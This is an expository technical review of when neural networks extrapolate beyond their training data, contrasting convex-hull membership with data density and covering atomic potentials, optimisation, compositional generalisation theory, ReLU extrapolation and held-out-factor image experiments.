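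They used principal component analysis to replace each long list with a few weighted sums of its entries, chosen to capture as much of the variation as possible. With two components, every test environment was inside the training hull. With somewhere between 10 and 20, almost none were, although a noticeable share stayed inside for copper, nickel, silicon and germanium. These were duplicates of training environments. With the duplicates removed, the share inside fell to zero at about 15 components for all six elements.

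A potential might still rely mainly on a few dimensions in which the test points are inside the hull, as Bonnasse-Gahot proposed for image networks. Zeni and colleagues tested this with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. For the gold cluster, the energy error kept falling until the model had about 20 components, and by then no test environment was inside the hull. Similarly, the potentials for the six elements reached their best accuracy only with enough components to put most test environments outside the hull.

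This result shows that a model can be accurate while working directly in a space where its test points are outside the hull. It doesn't contradict the result for image networks, because principal components are linear and need many dimensions to describe a curved surface that an autoencoder might describe with a few.

Zeni and colleagues proposed that accuracy depends instead on how densely the training data cover the area around a test point. They estimated this density in three steps. First, they inferred the data's intrinsic dimension, d, from the ratio between each point's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. This ratio tends to be smaller when d is larger. If density is roughly constant nearby, the chance that the ratio exceeds 2 is 1/2ᵈ, which is one half on a line, one quarter on a surface, and less than one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

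They then chose how many neighbours, k, to use for each test point. Too few neighbours make the estimate noisy, and too many mix sparse areas with dense ones, so they added neighbours until a statistical test indicated that the density was no longer constant. Finally, they drew a d-dimensional sphere around the test point, just large enough to reach the kth neighbour, and calculated

density = (k − 1) / (M × V),

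where M is the number of training points and V is the volume of the sphere. Subtracting 1 corrects for choosing the sphere so that it ends exactly at a training point.

We apply the formula to the 14-point data set, with d = 2 and k fixed at 3 for simplicity. The third-nearest training point to the edge point, (24, 63), is √5 units away, so V is 5π and the density is 2/(14 × 5π), or about 0.0091. The third neighbour is √116 units from the gap point and √200 from the corner point, which gives densities of about 0.0004 and 0.0002. The gap and corner points are on opposite sides of the hull boundary, but their densities differ by less than a factor of two. The edge point is outside the hull, and its density is 23 times the gap point's.

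In every data set Zeni and colleagues tested, the average error in the predicted forces rose as the density fell. They show this with averages over bands of similar density and do not report a correlation coefficient. These averages hide considerable scatter. Among test atoms with similar densities, the standard deviation of the error was about half the mean error. Density can therefore identify regions where a potential does badly on average, but gives only a rough idea of a particular atom's error. The exact relationship also varied with the material and the model.

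The distance to the nearest training point did about as well as this estimate, because V is proportional to rᵈ, where r is the radius of the sphere. For fixed k and d, the log density is a constant minus d × log r, so ranking points by density is the same as ranking them by distance to the kth neighbour. The disagreement among five potentials, each trained on a random 80% of the data, was also about as informative. A standard density estimate that ignored the intrinsic dimension did worse.

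In these results, hull membership is useless for predicting errors in atomic potentials because almost every test point has the same membership. It might still help predict errors in a space where half the points were inside the hull.

### Screening new cases

Chemists use the term "applicability domain" for the set of inputs on which they trust a model. A rule that defines the domain can fail by rejecting accurate predictions or by admitting inaccurate ones.

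In Barbiero and colleagues' results, accepting only the random forest's predictions inside the hull would raise its F1 score from 0.84 to 0.88. But this rule would also reject predictions that score 0.82, most of which were probably right. For the support vector machine, the gain is larger, from 0.78 to 0.85, and the rejected predictions score 0.76. For the atomic potentials, the rule would reject nearly everything except duplicates.

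The hull also includes cases in gaps between training points. Yousefzadeh gives the example of a medical model whose training patients were all aged 5 to 10 or 80 to 90. A patient aged 40 lies between the two groups, but the model has no data on anyone of a similar age. He measures such a gap by the distance from the new case to its nearest training point. His proposed "ambiguity measure" starts from the hull but still needs this distance to account for density. The measure increases with this distance and with the distance to the nearest class hull, and it decreases as the case moves away from the decision boundaries. The preprint's results section is empty, so it provides no evidence that the measure detects errors.

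The model's confidence cannot replace such a rule. Yousefzadeh proves that a classifier with a linear output layer must assign high confidence to any input far enough from its decision boundaries, even if the input is far from the training data. For one image network trained on CIFAR-10, any representation at least 5.07 units from the nearest boundary gets a confidence of at least 90%. The hull of the training representations is 10.4 units across, in a space he puts at 110 units across, so the network can make confident predictions far from its training data.

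Another common rule uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of the data relative to how much the data vary in that direction. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that several standard uncertainty formulas have this form. They write the variance of a prediction as

σ² = α² fᵀGf,

where f is the list of features of the new point, measured from the training mean, and G is essentially the inverse of the training data's covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The constant α converts the result into the units of the prediction, and users have to set it by comparing predictions with known answers. Without the extra term that some methods add to G for numerical stability, changing the units of a feature has no effect on the distance,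 because the spread of the data changes in proportion. This removes the dependence on units that affects ordinary distance.

The three rules disagree about the test points in the 14-point data set:

| Test point | In the hull? | Density from three neighbours | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, (18, 86) | Yes | 0.0004 | 1.4 |
| Corner, (12, 65) | No | 0.0002 | 3.2 |
| Edge, (24, 63) | No | 0.0091 | 1.3 |

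The hull admits only the gap point. A density rule with a cut-off of 0.001 admits only the edge point. Mahalanobis distance with a cut-off of 2 admits both, because it depends on the centre and spread of the data but not on any holes. All three reject the corner point. The hull has the advantage of needing no cut-off. The other two rules need one, ideally chosen by checking how error changes with density or distance on data with known answers.

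Density-based domains have become common in work on materials and molecules. Grasselli and colleagues describe a method by Schultz and others that estimates density in the space of a model's input features and sets its cut-off automatically. Test cases in sparse areas had larger errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. Zhu and others applied a similar idea to the internal representations of a neural network potential and found that predictions were more uncertain in sparse areas. This is weaker support, since a model's uncertainty can differ from its error.

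Density rules wrongly admit cases too. Chemists call a pair of molecules with similar structures but very different properties an "activity cliff". A new molecule may therefore be close to many training molecules and still have very different properties. In the earlier error limit of 2Lr, L is the maximum rate at which the true function can change. An activity cliff makes L very large, so the error can be large even when the distance r is small. Grasselli and colleagues point out that measures based only on the inputs don't account for how rough the target function is. They suggest learning a representation that moves such pairs apart, which would make distance informative again.

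### When an optimiser chooses the test point

Screening is a different problem when the model helps choose the case. An engineer might use a model to search thousands of designs for the one with the best predicted performance. The search favours good designs, but also designs that the model overrates.

Suppose 1,000 candidate designs are all equally good in reality. For the 990 designs close to past data, the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For the 10 designs far from past data, the standard deviation is 5. The average size of an error across all 1,000 designs is 0.83. Excluding the 10 distant designs reduces it only to 0.80, so a rule that excludes them hardly changes measured accuracy.

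The effect on the optimiser is much larger. It picks the design with the highest prediction, which here is the one with the largest positive error. When it can choose from all 1,000 candidates, it nearly always picks one of the 10 distant designs, and the prediction for its choice is too high by about 7.7 on average. When the rule excludes those 10, the average overestimate falls by more than half, to about 3.2.

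The rule can also reject many accurate predictions and still be useful. If it excluded 500 of the 990 reliable designs along with the 10 distant ones, it would be a poor guide to accuracy, since 98% of the designs it rejected would be as reliable as the ones it kept. But the optimiser would still have 490 reliable designs to choose from, and the predicted value of the one it chose would be too high by about 3.0.

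Any rule that excludes the distant designs would have this benefit. The hull is convenient because its membership test is a set of linear constraints, which an optimiser can include in its search. A limit on nearest-neighbour distance is harder to handle because the permitted region is a collection of overlapping balls, which is usually not convex. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno et al., 2021) uses the hull of past data as a "trust region" that the optimiser may not leave.

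If the predicted outcome is a linear function of the design and there are no other constraints, an optimiser restricted to the hull can't improve on the best past design. This is because the best value in the hull always occurs at one of its corners, and every corner is a past design. The optimiser can find new designs if the function is curved or if other constraints, such as a budget, rule out the corners. The hull can still include gaps in the data where the model might be badly wrong, and an optimiser can exploit an error there as easily as one outside the hull. Drawing a separate hull around each cluster of past designs would exclude the gaps between clusters, but it would also rule out blends of designs from different clusters.

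The same problem is more severe in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from a fixed log of past actions and their results, without trying anything new. The system learns a value function, which estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation. A common training method sets the target for each estimate to

reward now + γ × highest estimated value among the next actions,

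where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Taking the highest estimate is a small optimisation, so it favours overrated actions, and the error becomes part of the next target. If every step adds an overestimate of size ε, the total can reach ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the error from a single step. A system that could try the overrated action would discover the mistake, but one limited to a log can't.

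*When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (Li et al., 2022) studied value estimates inside and near the hull of the logged data and found that neural networks estimate values accurately inside it. This is evidence for the claim that learned systems succeed inside the hull. But the method built on this finding limits actions by a learned measure of distance from the data, and it allows some actions outside the range of the log. Rejecting a good action loses one possible improvement, whereas allowing a badly overrated one can distort the estimates for every action that leads to it.

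## What theory says networks do beyond their data

A finite data set alone cannot determine a function's value at a point it doesn't include, because changing the value there leaves the fit to the data unchanged. This is true both in the middle of the hull and far outside it. Any guarantee about new points therefore needs an assumption about the function as well as data. The earlier error limit of 2Lr assumes smoothness, so it loosens as the distance r grows. Assumptions about the function's structure can give much tighter limits, and some determine its value exactly at points well outside the hull.

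### Two edges of a square

Suppose each input is a point (a, b) in the unit square, and the training data consist of every point on the bottom edge (b = 0) and the left edge (a = 0). Their convex hull is the triangle where a + b ≤ 1. The other half of the square, including the corner (1, 1), is outside the hull.

Assume that the function is a sum, u(a) + v(b), where u and v can be any functions of one variable. Then

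f(a, b) = f(a, 0) + f(0, b) − f(0, 0),

because the right-hand side is u(a) + v(0) + u(0) + v(b) − u(0) − v(0). All three terms on the right are training answers, so the data fix the function on the whole square. If they give 1 at (0, 0), 3 at (1, 0) and 5 at (0, 1), the value at (1, 1) must be 3 + 5 − 1 = 7. The formula gives three training points the weights 1, 1 and −1. These sum to one, as the definition of the hull requires, but one of them is negative, which the definition forbids.

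Without that assumption, any function is allowed, and being inside the hull does not narrow the answer. The product a × b is zero on both edges, so if every training answer is zero, a × b and a function that is zero everywhere both fit the data. At (0.4, 0.4), which is inside the hull, they give 0.16 and 0. The function 100 × a × b also fits, and gives 16.

An assumption can also determine the answer completely and still be wrong. Suppose the training answers follow 1 + 2a along the bottom and 1 + 4b up the side. The only sum of a function of a and a function of b that fits is 1 + 2a + 4b, and the only product of two such functions that fits is (1 + 2a)(1 + 4b). At (1, 1), outside the hull, the sum gives 7 and the product gives 15. At (0.4, 0.4), inside the hull, they give 3.4 and 4.68. More data from those two edges can't distinguish them, but a single training point anywhere else in the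 square would rule out at least one.

### Guarantees for held-out combinations

The corner (1, 1) is a held-out combination because a = 1 and b = 1 both occurred in training, but never together. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) study the same arrangement in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, using images of two simple coloured shapes. In each training image, one shape keeps its standard position, size and colour while the other varies. The network has to draw the image from the properties of both shapes.

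They assume that the true image has the form C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)), where z₁ and z₂ are the properties of the two shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw each shape separately, and C combines the drawings. Their theorem covers models that use the correct C but have to learn φ₁ and φ₂. If such a model reproduces the training images, it also draws every new combination correctly, provided that the training data include every setting of each shape and reveal enough about how each drawing changes. (The proof also needs some smoothness and one starting point where the model's separate drawings are correct.)

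Which training images are enough depends on C, the rule that combines the two shapes into an image. If C adds the drawings together, the two edges are enough. If one shape can hide the other and the two are always in similar positions, the training images never show parts of the back shape. The data must then include images with the same back shape and the front shape elsewhere, so that every pixel of the back shape is visible at least once. In a test on all combinations, a standard network had an R² of −0.500, worse than always predicting the average image, while a network with the correct C built in reached 0.951, close to the maximum of 1.

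*Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a network that receives only the images. The network is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses each image into numbers and a decoder redraws the image from them. The decoder is additive, meaning that it draws one picture from each group of numbers and adds the pictures together. Under the paper's conditions, if the autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly, each group of numbers describes exactly one object. The decoder then draws correct images for every combination of the values that each group took individually in training. When each group is a single number, this set of combinations is Marcus's training space, applied to the learned numbers instead of the inputs. Networks that don't meet these conditions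 may not generalise inside that space.

Their test images show two balls that move up and down, and the training set omits every image with both balls in the upper half. If heights run from 0 to 1, the training region is L-shaped and the missing region is the square where both heights exceed 0.5. The hull's edge cuts this square in half along the line where the heights sum to 1.5. The point (0.6, 0.6) is inside the hull and (0.9, 0.9) is outside, but the theorem applies equally to both.

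The guarantee has several conditions, which limit its use on real photographs:

- The training region has to be a single connected piece. With two separate pieces, the encoder could use its first number for the red ball in one piece and for the blue ball in the other.
- The true images have to depend on the objects' properties in a sufficiently curved way. If the dependence is linear, a network can mix the numbers for different objects together and still reconstruct every training image.
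- No object can hide another, because a sum of pictures can't represent that.

Lachapelle and colleagues point out that even when each number describes one object, a decoder that can be any function may draw anything for an unseen combination.

A correct decoder also doesn't guarantee a correct encoder. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, show that an additive decoder can draw new combinations correctly while the encoder misreads the same images, because ordinary training doesn't constrain the encoder on those combinations. They add a training step that combines the numbers for objects in different training images, decodes the result into a new image, encodes that image again, and penalises any change in the numbers. Their proof assumes that the training region is convex in the space of object properties. A convex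 region is its own hull, so every combination it leaves out is outside the hull in that space. The theorem therefore guarantees extrapolation in the strict sense.

Sums allow no interaction between the parts, but some interaction is manageable if the training data cover it. Suppose the output is g(a, b) + h(b, c), where a, b and c each take ten values, making 1,000 combinations. For any fixed b, the first term depends only on a and the second only on c, so this is the two-edge problem again. Ten values of a with c fixed and ten values of c with a fixed make 19 combinations, since one is shared. Repeating this for each b takes 190 combinations, which determine all 1,000. But if a = 3 never occurs with b = 7, the data do not determine g(3, 7).

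*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a general condition of this kind for models in which concepts determine intermediate variables, each with its own direct inputs. A new combination of concepts is determined if, for every intermediate variable, some training combination covers the values that its direct inputs can take. Different variables can rely on different training combinations. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) applies a similar condition to reasoning in language models, in an informally stated theorem. The whole chain of steps can be new, but directly connected steps must have occurred together in training.

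### Straight lines outside the data

These theorems rely on an assumption deliberately built into the network. A standard network also has built-in assumptions, which come from the kind of units it uses and the way it learns. Many networks use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs plus a constant and output the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

When the input to a ReLU network moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, it can be written as t × v, where v is the direction and t is the distance. The weighted sum at each first-layer unit then has the form pt + q, which changes sign at most once. Beyond the last of these sign changes, every first-layer unit either stays at zero or changes at a constant rate. The same then holds for each later layer in turn, so the output of any finite ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in t, though this argument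 doesn't establish how large t must be.

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020), Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved how quickly predictions become linear for networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent on squared error. Along any direction, the slope comes within ε of its final value by a distance proportional to 1/ε, so halving the difference takes roughly twice the distance. The proof assumes the "neural tangent kernel regime", in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from random weights of a particular scale, and learns in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to kernel regression, an older method that is easier to analyse. Real networks don't meet them, but Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various widths and depths, and found that straight lines fitted the predictions with an R² above 0.99 even just outside the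 training range.

Suppose a network learns x² from inputs between −1 and 1. If it matches the curve's slope of 2 at the right edge of the data, it continues from there along the line 2x − 1.

| x | True value, x² | Straight continuation, 2x − 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 19 | 81 |

The error is (x − 1)², the square of the distance from the boundary. The hull claim is right that the network fails outside, but accuracy declines gradually with distance, as the density claim predicts, rather than dropping suddenly at the boundary.

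Networks with other units extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3. The output of the network with sigmoid units, which have upper and lower limits on their outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The output of the network with GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, grew roughly in a straight line in both directions. It returned about 1,100 at 200 and 1,180 at −200, where the correct answer is 40,000. Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when their units resemble the target function. Units that square their input can extrapolate a quadratic in a two-layer network, but not in a four-layer one, where repeated squaring produces higher powers.

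### When a straight line is right

If the true function is linear, a straight-line extrapolation can be correct at any distance from the data. But the data must determine the slope in every direction, because a ReLU network can have different slopes in different directions. For example, a ReLU network can represent both x and |x|, which agree on all positive numbers, so positive training inputs alone can't determine its output at −5.

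Xu and colleagues prove that, in the same idealised regime, a network with one hidden layer learning a linear function approaches that function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the training distribution includes a connected region that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. The convex hull of that region must contain the origin, since otherwise the region would miss every ray on one side of some hyperplane through the origin. Test points, however, can lie outside the hull.

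The network can learn a linear function exactly from 2d carefully chosen examples, one in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes. In 100 dimensions that is 200 examples, far fewer than interpolation would need, because a typical new point would still fall outside their hull.

Rocha and colleagues separate two requirements for extrapolating piecewise linear functions. The network must be able to represent the function, and the training data must cover every bend. A ReLU network trained on an interval containing zero can learn |x| and extrapolate it almost perfectly beyond that interval. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, it won't produce the other forty-seven.

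### Building the nonlinear step into a graph network

Most useful functions are not linear, but many consist of linear steps combined by a known nonlinear operation. Xu and colleagues propose that a network can extrapolate such functions if its designer builds in the nonlinear operation, so that the network has to learn only the linear steps. They test this on graph networks, which work on sets of points (nodes) joined by links. Each node has a list of numbers, which the network repeatedly updates using the lists of neighbouring nodes.

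One of their tasks is to find the shortest route from a starting node. The standard Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly applies the rule

new distance to a node = the smallest value, over its neighbours, of (distance to the neighbour + length of the link).

Suppose a node has two neighbours, at distances 3 and 5 from the start, joined to it by links of length 4 and 1. The two routes have lengths 7 and 6, so the node's new distance is 6. If the graph network takes the minimum over neighbours as a fixed operation, its learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the learned part can still work when the lengths are ten times larger.

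Many graph networks instead add up the contributions from all neighbours. The learned part must then imitate the minimum, which is nonlinear. It can do this within the training range but extrapolates linearly outside it. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the version with the built-in minimum had clearly lower errors on graphs with new sizes, structures or link lengths. The two designs differed much less within the training range.

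The proof of this effect covers only a simpler task than finding shortest paths, namely finding the largest number of links at any node. A network that takes a maximum over nodes learns this task correctly in the idealised regime if the training graphs are varied enough. Rings alone are not varied enough, because every node in a ring has exactly two links. For shortest paths, the evidence is experimental.

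Changing the inputs can have the same effect. In another task, the network predicts how objects move under gravity, given their masses, positions and velocities. Xu and colleagues added a feature for each pair of objects that contained the nonlinear part of the gravitational formula. They calculated it from the original inputs, so it added no new information, but it improved predictions for unseen masses and distances. The original network was therefore not limited by a lack of information in the data. This kind of repair requires someone to know the form of the law already.

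### Overconfidence and reversion to a constant

In a classifier, straight-line growth produces the kind of overconfidence that Yousefzadeh described far from the decision boundaries. A classifier computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, the higher-scoring class has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the difference between the scores. If both scores become straight-line functions of distance with different slopes, s keeps growing. If s starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network's confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20.

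Rocha and colleagues credit the general result to Hein and colleagues (2019), who showed that ReLU networks can give arbitrarily confident predictions far from the training data. They contrast it with work by Kang and colleagues, who found that predictions often revert to a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is the single prediction that minimizes average training error. For squared error, it is the mean of the training targets. For a standard classifier, it is the frequency of each class in training, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards predicting 10% for each.

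The two findings concern different situations. Networks become highly confident when their scores are piecewise linear and the input moves ever further along a ray. A photograph can't move along a ray indefinitely, because pixel values have a maximum. Kang and colleagues observed reversion on eight data sets with high-dimensional inputs, using convolutional networks and transformers (the architecture behind most language models). Such networks often contain normalisation layers, which rescale the internal numbers and stop them growing without limit. Rocha and colleagues suggest that a very unfamiliar input then has little effect on the output, which depends mostly on the constant terms in the final layer. Their own claim about runaway predictions covers only regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation.

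They also argue that because probabilities can't exceed 1, classifiers don't diverge. This limit can't explain reversion, since a confidence of 99.995% is also within it. Reversion depends on whether the differences between the scores grow or shrink.

Neither reverting to a constant nor continuing in a straight line is reliably safer. If a network learns x² from inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average training answer is 1/3. At x = 3, a network that reverts to this average is off by about 8.7, while one that continues in a straight line is off by 4. Rocha and colleagues argue that a plausible constant is in some ways more dangerous than a runaway value because people are less likely to suspect it. That is a fair concern for regression, but in a classifier with many balanced classes, reversion lowers the reported confidence, which gives users a warning they would not get from an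 overconfident network.

### Distant points that the data determine

Rocha and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. This claim concerns exact answers. The straight-line continuation of x² has the wrong structure, but it is off by only 0.01 at x = 1.1, which would be good enough for many purposes. Their most useful experiment tests only whether distance from the data shows which questions can be answered from the data.

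The target was sin(x² + y²), a pattern of ripples that depends only on the distance r from the origin. The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, with r between 1 and 2.2. The test points lay in the same quarter, with r between 2.2 and 4. The sine function repeats every 2π, or about 6.28, so two points have the same answer if their values of x² + y² differ by that amount. At r = 3, x² + y² is 9. Subtracting 6.28 gives 2.72, which is the value at r = 1.65, inside the training ring. Anyone who knows the period can find the answer at r = 3 from the training data.

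Together, the data and the period determine the answers at radii from 2.70 to 3.34 and from 3.68 to 4, which contained 56.3% of the test points. They do not determine the answers between 2.2 and 2.70, right beside the training ring, so the determined points were further from the data on average. Their mean distance to the nearest training point was 1.16, against 0.82 for the other test points. A detector that rejects distant points rejected both groups, including the determined majority. Disagreement among six networks was no better a guide, since it was higher on the determined points (0.78 against 0.57).

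The density claim is about whether a model is accurate, so this doesn't refute it. The six networks had an average error of 4.43 on the determined points and 4.21 on the rest, for a function whose values lie between −1 and 1. Anyone relying on those networks would have been right to reject both groups. The detector was wrong only about what a better model could have predicted. Rocha and colleagues had such a model, a program that searched through formulas and found sin(x² + y²), with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ on the determined points.

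The word "determined" also depends on the assumption. The training data cover only 0.61 of a period, so they never show the pattern repeating. The period comes from the formula, which the program could find because sine was on its list of allowed operations. When Rocha and colleagues removed sine, the program returned a wrong formula that fitted the training data far less well.

The percentage depends on which property of sine is assumed. Sine also satisfies sin(u + π) = −sin(u), and because the training data cover more than half a period, this property determines the answer at every test point. For example, at r = 2.4, just outside the training ring, x² + y² is 5.76. Subtracting π gives 2.62, the value of x² + y² at r = 1.62, where the answer is 0.5, so the answer at r = 2.4 must be −0.5. The 56.3% figure is therefore the share of test points whose answers follow from the data and one particular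 property of the law. Without an assumed property, the data determine none of the test answers.

### Extrapolation uncertainty in language models

One way to measure how much an assumption settles is to take all the models that satisfy it and match the data, and find how much they can disagree at a new point. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, define such a measure for language models, which assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. For a class of models and a distance δ, the extrapolation uncertainty is

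U(δ) = the largest value of TV(P, Q) at any text within δ of the training texts,

where P and Q are any two models in the class that give identical predictions on every training text. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any set of next tokens. It runs from 0 to 1. The distance between texts can be the number of positions at which their tokens differ.

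An analogous measure for the square would be zero everywhere if the class contained only sums, and unlimited even inside the hull if it contained all functions. By definition, U(δ) can't fall as δ grows, because it is a maximum and a larger δ allows more texts. This is not evidence that real models get worse with distance. U(δ) also measures disagreement between models rather than error, so a class containing a single model has zero uncertainty even if that model is wrong about every new text.

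Cen and colleagues use the measure to study a method that randomly alters the text before the model makes each prediction, during both training and use. They prove that if the method replaces each of the last few tokens with a random one with probability β, U(δ) is at most 2(1 − β)δ for any underlying model. Since total variation never exceeds 1, this bound is informative only when (1 − β)δ is below one half. That requires β above 0.5 for a text that differs from the training texts by one token, and above 0.9 for a text that differs by five. Replacing more than 90% of the last few tokens would destroy most of the meaning in that part of the text. The version they mainly test inserts synonyms instead, which is much gentler.

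Two of their other theorems compare models with and without the alterations. Both assume that if two altered models agree on the training texts, the original models they come from also agree there. Under this assumption, if the original class has zero uncertainty, the altered class does too. The alterations also reduce the uncertainty over all distances if any two texts lead to sufficiently similar distributions of altered texts. A follow-up paper, *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), learns the alterations during training, but its theorems are about whether the parameter estimates converge.

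The strongest result in the original paper is that uncertainty falls to zero if every new text produces the same distribution of altered texts as some training text. The model must then give the same prediction for both, so any two models that agree on the training text also agree on the new one. But that shared prediction may be wrong. For example, a method that replaced every prompt with random text would satisfy the condition, but the model would give the same distribution of answers to every question.

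## Experiments with held-out factors in images and programs

The proofs about held-out combinations cover networks whose designers built in the right structure. To test ordinary networks, researchers generate data from a few known factors, such as an object's size and position, and keep chosen values or combinations out of the training set. They then know exactly what is new about each test case, which is rarely possible with real photographs.

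Suppose every image shows one square, and its size and horizontal position each take ten values, numbered 0 to 9. Researchers can withhold:

- values in gaps within the range, such as sizes 2 and 7
- values beyond the range, such as sizes 8 and 9
- combinations of familiar values, such as large squares on the right.

With factor values as coordinates, the gaps are inside the training hull and the values beyond the range are outside it, while held-out combinations can be inside or outside. In pixel coordinates, nearly every test image would be outside the hull whichever values were held out, so these experiments can test the hull claim only in factor coordinates.

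Values beyond the training range are usually also further from the training data, so better accuracy in the gaps within the range would not by itself favour the hull claim over the density claim.

### Visual puzzles

For *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018), Barrett, Hill and colleagues generated 1.2 million training puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The solver picks the missing picture from eight candidates, so guessing scores 12.5%. One to four rules govern each puzzle, and each rule is a triple of a relation, a type of object and an attribute. For example, [progression, shape, colour] means the shade of the shapes increases along the rows or columns.

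The best network tested compared the pictures in pairs. The table gives its accuracy on new puzzles like those it trained on and on puzzles containing something withheld from training.

| What is new in the test puzzles | Training kind (%) | Test (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.0 | 62.6 | 0.4 |
| Colours and sizes in gaps | 79.0 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 19.5 |
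| Pairs of familiar triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 22.0 |
| Triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 44.4 |
| Any rule about the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 45.1 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 46.6 |
| Colours and sizes beyond the range | 69.3 | 17.2 | 52.1 |

Barrett and colleagues warn that the test sets may differ in difficulty, so the drops are more informative than the test scores. The scores below 20% are probably little better than guessing, since a network given only the eight candidates, without the grid, scored 22.4% on ordinary puzzles.

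The difference between 14.6 and 52.1 is weaker evidence for the hull claim than it appears, because the two tests also differ in how far the test values are from the training values. Colour and size each had ten values. For the gap test, the network trained on every second value, so each test value was one step from a training value. For the other test, it trained on the lower half and was tested on the upper half, which is one to five steps from the nearest training value. One of the five test values in the gap test was also just outside the training range, because alternate values out of ten can't include both ends.

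The network could partly recombine familiar triples, but it failed on new triples even though it had trained on each relation, object and attribute in them. Training it to also name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle raised accuracy on new pairs of triples from 41.9% to 56.3% and on new pairs of attributes from 27.2% to 51.7%. Accuracy on new triples barely changed, and accuracy on values outside the training range fell slightly, to 15.5%.

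Barrett and colleagues suspected that the network could not properly perceive colours and sizes beyond its experience. If so, its reasoning may not have caused the failures. The puzzles are visually complex, and a single one can contain up to 144 objects, according to *Slot Abstractors* (2024), which tested a newer method on them.

### Reading factor values from images

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested perception without reasoning. They trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 approaches, to predict the factor values in an image. The datasets included dSprites (simple flat shapes), Shapes3D (a coloured object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (photographs of objects on a robotic finger).

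Training used about 30% of the images. The gap test and the beyond-the-range test withheld the same number of values of each factor, so only the position of the missing values differed. The table gives R² (at most 1) for three of the approaches.

| Collection and network | Random test images | Gaps | Beyond the range | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, perceptron | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.26 | −0.11 |
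| dSprites, convolutional | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| dSprites, CoordConv | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Shapes3D, perceptron | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Shapes3D, convolutional | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Shapes3D, CoordConv | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.99 |

(CoordConv is a convolutional network that also receives the coordinates of each pixel. The dSprites scores are lower even on random test images partly because some shapes look the same at several rotations.)

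The hull claim predicts the wrong order for the ordinary convolutional network's dSprites results. In the combination test, every training image had a low value for at least one of horizontal position, vertical position and orientation. If we treat these labels as ordinary numbers and count the grid points, about 81% of the held-out combinations lie inside the training hull. In the beyond-the-range test, every test image lies outside the training hull, yet the network scored higher on these images than on the held-out combinations.

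Distance from the training images explains that result better. The average held-out combination is about eight grid steps from the nearest training image, while the average image beyond the range is about four steps away. But distance doesn't explain the results on Shapes3D, where the networks predict the factors of held-out combinations almost perfectly even though these are slightly further away than the images beyond the range (about 2.5 steps compared with 2).

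Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because the floor, walls and object always occupy roughly the same parts of the image. A network can read each colour from its own patch, and a new combination of colours puts nothing new in any one patch. The type of network also matters. On a version of dSprites without the ambiguous rotations, CoordConv scored 0.99 on held-out combinations, while the ordinary convolutional network scored 0.53.

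### Where predictions go beyond the range

When only one factor was beyond its range, the networks still read the other factors about as well as usual. They placed the unfamiliar one too close to its training average. Schott and colleagues measured this with the ratio

r = |prediction − training average| / |true value − training average|,

which was mostly between 0 and 1. If the training positions run from 0 to 24 and average 12, a prediction of 20 for a true position of 30 gives r = 8/18, or 0.44. A prediction at the edge of the range, 24, would also give a ratio below 1. The ratio therefore doesn't show whether predictions stop at the edge or retreat further.

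On Shapes3D, the models' predictions fell further back into the training range. A model that predicted every value seen in training perfectly, and gave the nearest training value for each unseen one, would score about 0.92 outside that range, but the convolutional network scored 0.49.

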